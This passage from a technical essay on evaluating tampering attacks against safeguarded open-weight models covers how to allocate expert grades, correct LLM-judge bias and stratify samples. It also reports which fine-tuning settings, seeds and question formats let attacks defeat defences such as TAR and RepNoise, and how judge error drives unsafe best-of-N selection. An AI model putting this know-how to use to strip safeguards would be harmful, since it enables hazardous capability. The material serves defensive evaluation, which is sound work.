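A checkpoint can get a high judge score because its answers are good or because the judge has overrated them, and choosing the highest scores selects for both. Suppose that usable shares and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed across the 240 checkpoints, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The top checkpoint will then score about 0.40 above the mean on average, and about half of that will be error. The judge's ranking is still the best guess available in this case, because the errors have the same spread for every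 checkpoint.

The ranking becomes much less reliable when the judge makes larger errors on bad candidates than on good ones. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show this with a toy problem in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A program draws N answers from a model, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest score. Of the answers drawn, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but also pass, and the other 60% are correctly rejected. The safe answers that pass have a true value of 0.8, and their scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe answers that pass have a true value of 0.2, and their scoring error has a standard deviation of 1.0.

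The fraction of returned answers that are unsafe rises from 0.023 with N = 1 to 0.9996 with N = 8,192, while the average true value of the chosen answer falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. With more draws, the rare unsafe answers have more chances of an enormous overestimate, which a safe answer can hardly ever match. When Wachi and colleagues gave safe and unsafe answers the same error, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the unsafe fraction fell to zero by N = 32. The harm therefore comes from searching with a score whose errors are largest for the wrong candidates, not from the size of the search itself. A judge that sometimes greatly overrates damaged checkpoints would produce such a score.

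The team is in a better position than this because it ranks 240 checkpoints, not thousands of single answers, and sends 24 of them to experts instead of trusting the top one. Each score is also a mean over 100 answers, so errors that vary from answer to answer largely cancel. Averaging does not correct A's score, though, because the judge consistently overrates A's style.

Wachi and colleagues also tested real models at a scale closer to the team's. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts and used another model to identify the unsafe ones. As N rose from 1 to 256, the unsafe share of the chosen answers changed moderately, rising from 9.1% to 13.4% with one scoring model and falling to 6.8% with another.

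In the toy problem, each answer is drawn independently. A search program like TamperBench's instead uses earlier harm scores to choose the next attack settings, so it may steer whole runs towards whatever the scorer overrates. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such feedback could make the problem worse, but they do not analyse it. A simple precaution is to screen with a different judge from the one that guided the attacks.

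### Spreading the judge calls

One judge call per answer is usually enough for ranking checkpoints, though testers often average several because a judge may score the same answer differently from one call to the next. If repeated scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 0.2, the resulting error in a mean over 100 answers is only 0.02. Four calls per answer would reduce that error to 0.01, but they would take 72,000 extra calls and A would still be overrated by 0.50.

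Repeated calls are more useful when the score of a single answer matters, such as when choosing which answers to show the experts. Saha and colleagues recommend calling the judge a few times on every answer to estimate the variance of its scores, then giving each further call to the answer with the highest ratio of variance to calls so far. The number of calls ends up roughly proportional to the variance. With 20 calls for two answers whose variances are 0.01 and 0.04, the first gets 4 calls and the second gets 16, so both means have a standard error of 0.05. An even split would give standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.06. In their experiments, the method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst error.

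*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team with several judges should spend all its calls for each answer on the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. A one-cent judge with a variance of 0.04 would be a better choice than a five-cent judge with a variance of 0.01. However, both methods assume that a judge's errors average out to zero, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. A cheap judge that reliably overrates fluent nonsense has a very low variance and would receive most of the calls. The money is better spent on a second judge from another developer, because disagreement between the two can at least point to answers that an expert should read.

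### Checking the judge with a few expert grades

Only expert grades can show whether the judge is biased, so the team should collect some before it settles the shortlist. Suppose it uses 60 of its 600 grades for this, ten on each attack type. The standard error of a usable share based on ten answers can be as high as 0.16, so the check would probably reveal an attack type that the judge overrates by 0.50, as it does checkpoint A. It would not reliably detect an error of 0.10. If one type is badly overrated, ranking within types already limits the damage, and the team can give some of that type's places to other types.

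The simplest method is to draw answers at random within each attack type. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs fewer human grades to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Several other models first score all the answers, and the team calculates how well the judge agrees with those models over the whole set. The team then draws 20 random subsets of the size the experts can grade, calculates the same agreement within each, and sends the experts the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole set.

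On 15 datasets, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human grades for the same accuracy. It also did better than taking equal numbers of answers from each level of the judge's scores. In a medical case study, it saved about $1,040 worth of expert time.

The method assumes that the other models' disagreements with the judge are a fair guide to the experts' disagreements with it. If all the models give high scores to the same fluent errors, the chosen subset may be no better than a random one. The method also targets a single correlation for the whole set, which could be reasonably high even if the judge's scores were badly wrong for one attack type. A team that uses the method for screening should therefore choose a subset within each attack type and compare the judge's mean score with the experts' usable share for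 that type.

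## Dividing grades among attacks, runs, questions and graders

Experts cannot read every answer, as the judge can, so the team has to decide how many checkpoints to include and how many answers the experts will grade from each. With 600 grades, it could collect 50 on each of 12 checkpoints, or two or three on each of 240. The second plan gives a much more precise estimate of average recovery because answers from the same checkpoint tend to be similar in quality.

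### Why grades differ

Grades vary with the attack type, the run's hyperparameters and random seed, the point at which the team saved the checkpoint, the question and the grader. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it may also answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

Which of these add error depends on whether the team wants to describe the checkpoints it has or predict what new runs would achieve:

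| Source of variation | Error in the mean of the 240 checkpoints | Error in a prediction for new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | None, if experts grade every type | None, if the new runs use the same six types |
| Hyperparameters, seed, moment of saving | None, if experts grade every checkpoint equally | Yes, and only more runs reduce it |
| Question | None, if experts grade every question equally often | Yes, if the result should hold for other questions |
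| Chance in the answer | Yes, because experts read only some answers | Yes |
| Grader | Yes | Yes |

A lucky seed is part of the result if the estimate covers only the 240 existing checkpoints. An estimate for new runs treats those checkpoints as a sample, so some uncertainty would remain even with perfect grades on all 24,000 answers.

Statisticians call a source of variation fixed when the conclusions cover only the cases studied, and random when those cases stand for a larger set. The essay-scoring study *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats writing tasks and raters as random because its conclusions should hold for other tasks and raters. Our team's attack types are best treated as fixed, because the team picked the six deliberately and results from them don't show what a seventh would do. Hyperparameters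 count as random only if the team drew them at random from a stated range, so those chosen by a search program don't count.

Hyperparameters can matter more than the attack type. The average scores for TamperBench's six types of malicious fine-tuning differed by only 0.08, but each came from the best of 40 trials, which hides the weaker runs. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack, and it held Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score to 0.07. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model in that test scored at least 0.82.

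Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared their own defence, BECON, with an earlier one called RepNoise. They measured the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful after LoRA fine-tuning. When they moved one hyperparameter from one tested value to the next, the figure for RepNoise jumped from 9.6% to 54.5%. The length of training even changed which defence looked better:

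| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | BECON | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest training | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| Medium-length training | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| Longest training | 52.5% | 55.8% |

A team that tested only the medium length would have preferred RepNoise, and one that tested only the longest would have seen little difference.

### How seeds and small changes overturned earlier results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how much a result could depend on the seed. They re-tested the models released by the developers of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. The original test code for RepNoise kept the attacker's training texts in a fixed order, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the texts and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the most harmful of the five runs scored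 almost the same as the undefended model.

They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. The TAR developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The original figures were plausible, since they all fell within the range of the new runs, but using one run per attack had made the defence look much stronger than it was.

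Changes to the set-up also affected the results. Attacks on both defences became more consistent and more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one. A small change to the training schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR dependable. The format of the questions could also change the score. Before any attack, the first released version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio when it received the questions in the benchmark's plain format. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person identify the chosen option in its free-form reply. A second version of TAR did not have this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

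Qi and colleagues describe the original TAR study as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the updated version of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claims resistance to attacks of only hundreds of steps. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR into three models themselves, it lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

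For the running example, these results support varying both settings and seeds within the 40 runs of each attack type. Running 40 different settings with one seed each tests the most settings and usually gives the best estimate of an average over settings, but the team could not then tell whether a weak result came from the settings or the seed. Repeating a few settings with new seeds would show how much the seed matters, and repeating the strongest ones would give the team more chances to find the worst case.

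### What correlated grades are worth

Let ρ be the correlation between the grades of two answers from the same checkpoint. It is also the share of the total variance in grades that comes from differences between checkpoints. A second answer from the same checkpoint is as informative as an answer from a new one if ρ is 0, and adds no information if ρ is 1, because all answers from a checkpoint then get the same grade.

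With k grades per checkpoint, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for the same number of independent grades. The factor by which it grows is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of grades by the design effect gives the number of independent grades they are worth. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the mean usable share is 0.25. The three plans below all use 600 grades:

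| Checkpoints | Grades on each | Design effect | Worth in independent grades | Standard error of average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 10.8 | about 56 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 10 | 2.8 | about 214 | 0.07 |
| 240 | 2.5 | 1.3 | about 460 | 0.05 |

With only 12 checkpoints, a few unusually strong or weak ones can shift the whole average, however carefully the experts grade them.

These figures apply to predictions for new runs, with the runs treated as a random sample. The widest plan is even more precise for estimating the mean of the 240 existing checkpoints. It includes every checkpoint, so differences between them add no error, and its 600 grades give about as much precision as grading 750 answers drawn at random from the full set. The plan with 12 checkpoints hardly improves, because it leaves out the other 228.

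A ρ of 0.2 implies that usable shares vary a lot between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 in this example. If the standard deviation were 0.10, ρ would be about 0.05, and 50 grades on each of 12 checkpoints would be equivalent to roughly 170 independent grades. The widest plan would still give the equivalent of more than three times as many.

The team will not know ρ in advance. The judge's scores can provide a rough guess, and the first expert grades can improve it if some checkpoints have at least two grades. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar approach for automatic graders. It uses a pilot to estimate how much each source contributes to the variance, then projects the error for other numbers of questions, prompt wordings and repeats. According to the paper, the recommendations depend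 on which prompts and judges the pilot includes, and the method is a diagnostic tool, not a mechanical rule.

Answers to the same question also resemble one another, because some questions are harder than others. With m checkpoints, q different questions and n grades in total, spread evenly, the variance of the mean is approximately:

V_checkpoint / m + V_question / q + V_rest / n

The V terms are the variances from checkpoints, from questions and from everything else. Suppose they make up 20%, 10% and 70% of the total. If the team spreads 600 grades evenly over 240 checkpoints and 100 questions, those grades give as much precision as about 333 independent grades for a result that should also hold for new questions. Using the same ten questions throughout would reduce that number to about 83. Each checkpoint should therefore get its own random selection of questions, with every question used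 six times overall.

### The best number of grades per checkpoint

A team that has not yet run its attacks must pay for each checkpoint as well as for the grades. Let c1 be the cost of adding a checkpoint and c2 the cost of a grade. Then m checkpoints with k grades each cost m(c1 + k × c2), and the variance of the mean is proportional to (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) / m. For a fixed budget, the best k is the one that minimises the product of cost and variance:

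(c1 + k × c2)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = c1ρ + c2(1 − ρ) + c2ρk + c1(1 − ρ)/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k while the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

k = sqrt((c1/c2)(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a new checkpoint costs as much as eight grades and ρ is 0.2, the best k is sqrt(8 × 4), or about 6. Suppose a team has a total budget equal to the cost of 600 grades and must pay for its checkpoints out of it:

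| Grades per checkpoint | Checkpoints it can afford | Worth in independent grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 3 | 55 | 117 |
| 6 | 43 | 129 |
| 12 | 30 | 113 |
| 50 | 10 | 48 |

Anything from 3 to 12 grades per checkpoint works nearly as well as 6, so rough estimates of ρ and the cost ratio are good enough. The adversarial fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 processor-hours each. At an assumed 3 dollars per processor-hour and 25 dollars per grade, a checkpoint would cost about as much as four grades, and the best k would be 4.

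In the running example, the checkpoints already exist, so c1 is 0. The formula then gives k = 0, but each checkpoint needs at least one grade, so the best value is 1. The team should therefore cover as many checkpoints as possible before grading any of them again. With 600 grades, half the checkpoints get two grades and the other half get three. The team can refine this allocation by setting quotas for the strata it formed from judge scores.

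This plan would be a poor way to find the worst checkpoint. Suppose nearly all the checkpoints have a usable share of 0.25 and the experts grade two answers from each. About 15 of these checkpoints would produce two usable answers by luck. Checkpoint B from the screening example, with a usable share of 0.55, would do so only 30% of the time. After 50 grades, the standard error of B's usable share would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish B clearly from the checkpoints at 0.25.

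### Whether different attacks test the same weakness

If two attack types always succeeded or failed together, the team could treat them as one group and use fewer grades. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through unlearning. It applied 11 attacks to each version, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model, and recorded how much each attack raised each version's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

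Principal component analysis looks for a few patterns that can reproduce most of a large table. Applied to attack success, with more weight on the models where unlearning had worked well and done little other damage, it found three components that explained 89% of the variation. A model's resistance to some of the attacks is therefore a good guide to its resistance to others. Attacks that worked in similar ways also tended to succeed on the same models, but pruning (removing some of the model's weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved more like certain prompt attacks than like malicious fine-tuning.

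The two kinds of malicious fine-tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning, stood apart from all the other attacks and differed considerably from each other. A tampering test most needs to cover these attacks, so the team should keep them as separate attack types. Variants of one method are better candidates for merging, as are attacks that have succeeded on the same models in earlier tests. But even attacks that correlate perfectly can differ in strength. If one always recovered 0.3 more than the other, dropping the stronger one would lower both the average and the worst case.

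The 89% figure probably also makes the attacks look more alike than they would on unrelated models. All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of the 65 were checkpoints from eight training runs, with eight checkpoints per run. If resistance had a correlation of 0.5 among checkpoints from the same run, the design effect would be 4.5, and the 64 models would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points are not independent and do not use their p-values as formal tests. The analysis also compares many defended models, whereas the team is comparing many attacks on one. It can help the team form groups, but it can't predict which of the 40 runs in a group will recover the most.

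Using diverse attacks still has some value when the attacks overlap. Che and colleagues tried to predict the worst result among the prompt attacks from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. The best combinations usually included several families of attack. When estimating the average result, every family should therefore get some grades, even one whose judge scores look unremarkable.

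### One grader per answer or several

The team can have 600 answers read once or 300 read twice. For a mean, reading more answers is better. Suppose real differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.15 and inconsistency between graders adds 0.04. The two plans then compare as follows:

- 600 answers read once: (0.15 + 0.04)/600 = 0.00032
- 300 answers read twice: 0.15/300 + 0.04/600 = 0.00057

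With a fixed number of grades, grading each answer twice halves the number of answers in the sample. The second grade reduces only the graders' part of the error, so the standard error of the mean is about a third larger than if each answer were graded once.

Two studies of human ratings support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced study of explanations for what single neurons in a network respond to, found that one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets, depending on the method of combining ratings.

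Other studies recommend far more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest ratings that would give a reproducible comparison between models. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, but the best design almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, using simulated data, that extra raters helped more with mean absolute error, while extra items helped more with a metric based on wins.

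The disagreement is mostly about what the ratings are for. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, which presents the findings of *Forest vs Tree*, uses the example of whether a comment is toxic. People reasonably differ on this, and the researchers also want to measure how they split, so they need many opinions on each comment. Whether a laboratory procedure would work is much closer to having one right answer, and the team wants only the proportion of procedures that would work. One grader per answer is therefore the better default for estimating average recovery. A second opinion is more useful for borderline answers, or when the result for a single checkpoint matters a great deal.

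The team still needs to know how often its graders disagree. With 600 grades, it could have 540 answers graded once and a random 60 of them graded again by a second grader. If the graders often disagree, the grading guide probably needs more work, and extra grades under the same guide would not fix the disagreement.

The error from a consistently strict grader does not shrink as that person reads more answers. If graders' average verdicts differ with a standard deviation of 0.05, a panel of three leaves an error of about 0.03 in the usable share, however many answers they read. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised both the budget and the number of raters needed for a significant result. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

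Each expert should receive a random mix of answers from all six attack types, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. If one expert graded all the LoRA answers and another graded all the answers from full fine-tuning, a difference in their strictness would look like a difference between the attacks.

### Grades for the safeguarded and reference models

A team without earlier results for the safeguarded and reference models has to grade them out of the same budget. Errors in the three usable shares affect recovery according to this approximation:

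variance of R ≈ [Var(p_tampered) + (1 − R)² × Var(p_safeguarded) + R² × Var(p_reference)] / (p_reference − p_safeguarded)²

An error in the safeguarded model's usable share matters much more than an error in the reference model's when recovery is near 0, and much less when recovery is near 1. At a recovery of 0.5 the two errors matter equally, but the reference model needs more grades because a usable share of 0.45 is harder to estimate than one of 0.05.

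With an average recovery of 0.5 and ρ still at 0.2, the best split of 600 grades is roughly the first one below:

| Tampered checkpoints | Safeguarded model | Reference model | Standard error of average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 80 | 180 | 0.08 |
| 560 | 20 | 20 | 0.16 |

Even the better split has a standard error well above the 0.05 the team could achieve if it already knew both baselines. The standard error may also be slightly higher than the table implies, because the reference model would have to answer most of the 100 questions twice to supply 180 answers, and a second answer to the same question usually adds less information.

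The team can reuse the baseline grades for every later attack on the same safeguarded model, and the reference grades when comparing several safeguards built on the same model. An error in a baseline changes the measured recovery of every checkpoint but not their order, so a team still looking for the worst checkpoint can postpone most of the baseline grading.

The same experts should grade the baselines and the tampered checkpoints, ideally mixed in one batch. If a strict panel lowers all three usable shares by the same amount, or by the same proportion, the effect cancels out of the recovery formula. In practice it won't cancel completely, because a share of 0.05 has little room to fall. All the models should answer the same questions in the same format. In the plain format, TAR's first version appeared to have almost no hazardous knowledge before any attack. A team that used that score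 as the baseline and then tested the tampered checkpoints in the chat format would have credited the attacks with recovering knowledge that the model had never lost.

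## Estimating average recovery from a stratified sample

Even if the team spreads grades across as many checkpoints as possible, it must still choose which of the 24,000 answers the experts will read. Judge scores can make that choice much more efficient. The team sorts the answers into strata by score, samples each stratum separately, and gives more grades to the strata where experts' verdicts vary most. A poor judge makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because the usable share is estimated only from the experts' grades.

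### The stratified mean

Each attack type in the running example supplied the same number of answers. With equal weights, average recovery therefore depends only on the mean usable share of all 24,000. Suppose the team spends all 600 grades on this mean and sorts the answers into three strata:

| Stratum | Share of answers | Answers | Usable share (unknown to the team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low judge scores | 70% | 16,800 | 2% |
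| Middle judge scores | 20% | 4,800 | 30% |
| High judge scores | 10% | 2,400 | 60% |

The team sorted whole checkpoints by mean score for the shortlist. Sorting individual answers is better for estimating the average, since even a strong checkpoint gives some useless answers.

The stratified mean weights each stratum by its size:

p̂ = Σ_h a_h × ȳ_h

Here a_h is the share of all answers in stratum h, and ȳ_h is the fraction of that stratum's graded answers that experts accept. With the true usable shares, the result is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.134, or 13.4%. Average recovery is then (0.134 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.21.

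The variance of the estimate is:

Var(p̂) = Σ_h a_h² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h)

Experts grade n_h of the stratum's N_h answers, and S_h is the standard deviation of the grades they would give if they graded all N_h. For yes-or-no grades, S_h is very nearly sqrt(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the stratum's usable share. The 1/N_h term lowers the variance because graded answers contribute no sampling error. The calculations below omit this term because it makes almost no difference when only 2.5% of the answers are graded.

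### Proportional and Neyman quotas

Proportional quotas divide the grades among the strata in proportion to the number of answers in each, here 420, 120 and 60 grades. A simple random sample would have roughly this mix, but it might by chance include too many high-scoring answers. Proportional quotas remove that source of error.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes account of how much the grades vary within each stratum:

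n_h = n × a_h S_h / Σ_j a_j S_j

where n is the total number of grades. In the low-scoring stratum, experts reject almost everything, so the standard deviation is only 0.14. It is 0.46 in the middle stratum and 0.49 in the high one. Neyman allocation therefore takes grades away from the low-scoring answers:

| Sampling | Low | Middle | High | Standard error of usable share | Standard error of recovery |
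|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 420 | about 120 | about 60 | 1.4 points | 0.035 |
| Proportional quotas | 420 | 120 | 60 | 1.2 points | 0.029 |
| Neyman quotas | 246 | 231 | 123 | 1.0 points | 0.024 |

A simple random sample would need about 870 grades to match the standard error of the proportional quotas and about 1,220 to match that of the Neyman quotas. These standard errors apply to the 24,000 existing answers. The design effect would make them larger for new runs.

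The stratum weights are essential when quotas are unequal. Under the Neyman quotas, experts would accept about 148 of the 600 answers, or 25%. If the team calculated average recovery from that raw fraction, it would get 0.49, more than twice the true value.

The team can also form the score strata separately within each attack type to report a mean for each type. With 100 grades per type and proportional quotas, the standard error of each type's mean recovery would be about 0.07, assuming the types have similar mixes of answers. If the attack types have unequal weights, a_h becomes the stratum's share of the total weight.

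Neyman allocation is hard to use in practice because it requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which the team doesn't know before the experts start grading.

### Correcting the average with judge scores

Judge scores can also help after the grading. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with automatic scores for every item:

p̂ = ȳ_sample + b × (s̄_all − s̄_sample)

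Here ȳ_sample is the fraction of graded answers that experts accept, s̄_sample is the mean judge score of the graded answers, and s̄_all is the mean judge score of all 24,000 answers. The coefficient b sets the strength of the correction. Suppose experts accept 15% of a simple random sample whose mean judge score is 0.32, while the mean over all the answers is 0.30. The sample mean is 0.02 above the overall mean, so with b = 1 the correction lowers the estimate from 15% to 13%.

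If the judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because the error appears in both judge means and cancels. The judge's usefulness depends on how closely its scores vary with the experts' grades. The best coefficient is approximately the covariance between grades and scores divided by the variance of the scores. If the scores are unrelated to the grades, the best coefficient is 0 and the formula returns the experts' average.

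In Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, the correction takes place separately in each stratum:

p̂ = Σ_h a_h × [ȳ_h + b_h × (s̄_all,h − s̄_sample,h)]

The coefficient can then be larger where the judge is more reliable. Fisch and colleagues tested the method on document summaries, answers to questions and galaxy images, using ten strata based on the automatic scores. For the summaries, 300 human ratings combined with automatic scores gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 human ratings alone.

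That saving came from strata, unequal quotas and correction together. The study compared the full method with human ratings alone and with unstratified correction, but not with a stratified mean of human ratings, so it can't show how much the correction would add for a team that already has strata.

In theory, stratifying by judge score and correcting the estimate with judge scores remove much of the same variance. Suppose every answer in the example's three strata had a judge score equal to its stratum's usable share (0.02, 0.30 or 0.60). Correcting a simple random sample with these scores would lower the variance by 31%, and so would stratifying with proportional quotas. Doing both would also lower it by 31%, because all answers in a stratum would have the same score, leaving nothing to correct. Real scores vary within a stratum, but they vary less when the strata are narrower.

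### How much each use of the scores adds

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this overlap on data that people had already labelled in full. They hid the human labels, let each method reveal only the ones it asked for, and compared its estimate with the mean of all the labels. They repeated this thousands of times for each method. The data came from two kinds of task:

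- In AlpacaFarm (648 items), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017), people had chosen between two responses. Two language models served as judges.
- In AttributedQA, 19 question-answering systems had each answered the same 1,000 questions. The labels recorded whether most of five raters thought the cited evidence supported the answer, and an existing automatic scorer, AutoAIS, provided the scores.

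For Chatbot Arena, the team also estimated how a model's results differed between two groups of opponents. This made eight preference tests (four targets with two judges each), plus one test for each of the 19 systems. The main budget covered a quarter of the items. The reference method divided the items into ten score bins within any existing groups, such as task categories. It then used proportional quotas and took the stratified mean without correction. Liu and colleagues compared methods by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true mean.

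None of these labels is an expert's grade of a hazardous answer. Judging which of two chatbot replies is better is very different from judging whether a laboratory procedure would work. The exact gains are therefore weak evidence of what a tampering test would achieve, but the reasons why methods succeeded or failed should still apply.

The strata themselves were useful. Removing the score bins raised squared error by 7% to 62% in the preference tests and almost tripled it for one AttributedQA system. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores within each group, the benefit disappeared, so it must have come from the information in the scores. With labels for only 5% of the items, which is closer to the team's 2.5%, the bins still reduced squared error by 6% to 36% in the preference tests and by 32% to 66% for the AttributedQA systems.

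Correction added very little once the ten bins were in place. Even with the best possible fixed coefficients, which Liu and colleagues calculated from all the hidden labels, squared error fell by only 1.00% to 5.27%. For the team, the upper figure would be equivalent to about 33 extra grades. A real team has to estimate the coefficients from the labels it buys. A cautious method of doing so, which shared one coefficient across strata, changed squared error by between −2.5% and +0.5%. Estimating a separate coefficient for every stratum raised the error by 3% to 9% in all eight preference tests.

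Correction helped much more without score bins. In the preference tests, three ways of calibrating the judge's scores to the human labels reduced squared error by 3.5% to 38% without bins. With five bins, the same methods changed squared error by between −2% and +3%. Correction is therefore most useful when experts have already graded a simple random sample and it is too late to set quotas. The team's three strata are wider than those in the study, so correction might still help a little, but dividing the strata further would have much the same effect without requiring the team to estimate coefficients.

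### When a confident judge takes grades from the wrong stratum

The judge's scores can also supply the missing standard deviations for Neyman allocation. For yes-or-no grades, the simplest method is to take the mean judge score in a stratum, s̄_h, as a guess at the stratum's usable share, and use sqrt(s̄_h(1 − s̄_h)) as the standard deviation. Fisch and colleagues proposed using a judge's confidence in this way. The method requires no expert grades, but the scores have to be calibrated as probabilities.

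In the study by Liu and colleagues, quotas of this kind lowered squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The change in squared error ranged from −49.5% to +71.7%. In the best case, 600 grades would be as accurate as about 1,190 under proportional quotas, and in the worst case, as accurate as about 350. In the preference tests, the change ranged only from −7.1% to +3.9%.

The best result came from a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation in the human labels. The method correctly moved labels from those strata to others where people's verdicts differed. In the worst case, the scores in the highest stratum were almost 1, so the predicted variation was very small and the method cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. But raters had rejected 23% of the answers there, so the stratum still contributed a lot of uncertainty, and five labels were far too few to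 measure it.

The largest increases in error, 72% and 51%, occurred in the two systems that used AutoAIS to rerank their candidates. This is probably because choosing candidates by AutoAIS score tends to produce answers that score very high, whether or not people agree with the scores. The same could happen in a tampering test if the judge that guided the attacks also set the quotas, so the team should use a different judge to set them, as in screening.

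Suppose the judge in the running example is overconfident, with mean scores of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.998 in the three strata, while the usable shares are still 2%, 30% and 60%. The quotas become 291, 296 and 13. With only 13 grades for the high-scoring answers, the standard error rises to 1.6 points, higher than with a simple random sample.

A minimum quota is the most direct remedy. For example, the team could guarantee every stratum at least half its proportional quota, or 30 grades for the high-scoring answers. It could also average the judge-based quotas with the proportional ones. Both methods remove most of the damage:

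| Quotas | Standard error if the judge's guesses are right | Standard error if the judge is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-based | 0.97 points | 1.57 points |
| Judge-based, with at least half the proportional quota | 0.97 points | 1.20 points |
| Average of judge-based and proportional | 1.01 points | 1.16 points |
| Proportional | 1.15 points | 1.15 points |

Either remedy keeps most of the gain when the judge is right and costs very little compared with proportional quotas when it is wrong.

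Results from Liu and colleagues support mixing the two kinds of quota. In one set of tests, a fifth of the labels followed proportional quotas and the rest followed the judge's scores. Error was lower than under purely proportional quotas for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, up from 13 when all the labels followed the judge's scores. Squared error was still higher for the two reranking systems, but only by 25% and 15%.

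Making the scores less extreme before calculating the quotas has a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues changed a probability of 0.8 to about 0.67, and adjusted the others by the same formula, squared error fell in 20 of 27 tests. Making the probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26. In one test, the error fell even though the less extreme scores were less accurate on average, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from moving the quotas closer to proportional.

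Fisch and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model judged chatbot answers. The model's confidence was poorly calibrated, and they described the resulting quotas as "overly aggressive" at larger sample sizes.

### Choosing single answers by the judge's uncertainty

A team can apply the same idea to single answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every item its own probability of receiving a human label, which is higher where the model's prediction is less certain. In the terms of the running example, their estimate is:

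p̂ = (1/N) × Σ_i [s_i + (y_i − s_i) × g_i / π_i]

There are N answers. For answer i, s_i is the judge score, y_i is the expert grade and π_i is the probability of selection. The indicator g_i is 1 if experts grade the answer and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π_i makes each graded answer represent the similar answers that the experts did not read. If every answer has the same selection probability, the method becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference with b = 1. For yes-or-no grades, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as 2 × min(s_i, 1 − s_i), which is highest for a score of 0.5.

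The formula is unbiased as long as every answer has some chance of selection, but one confident scoring mistake can change the estimate substantially. An answer with a score of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.02. If the average uncertainty is 0.5, that answer's chance of selection is 0.001, compared with an average of 0.025. If the team draws it and an expert rejects it, the estimated usable share falls by 0.99 / 0.001 / 24,000, or about 4 percentage points.

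Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based probabilities with equal ones. With an even mixture, the answer would have a 0.013 probability of being sampled, and rejecting it would lower the estimate by only 0.3 points. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture according to how reliable the uncertainty scores are. They say the method is never worse than sampling every item with equal probability.

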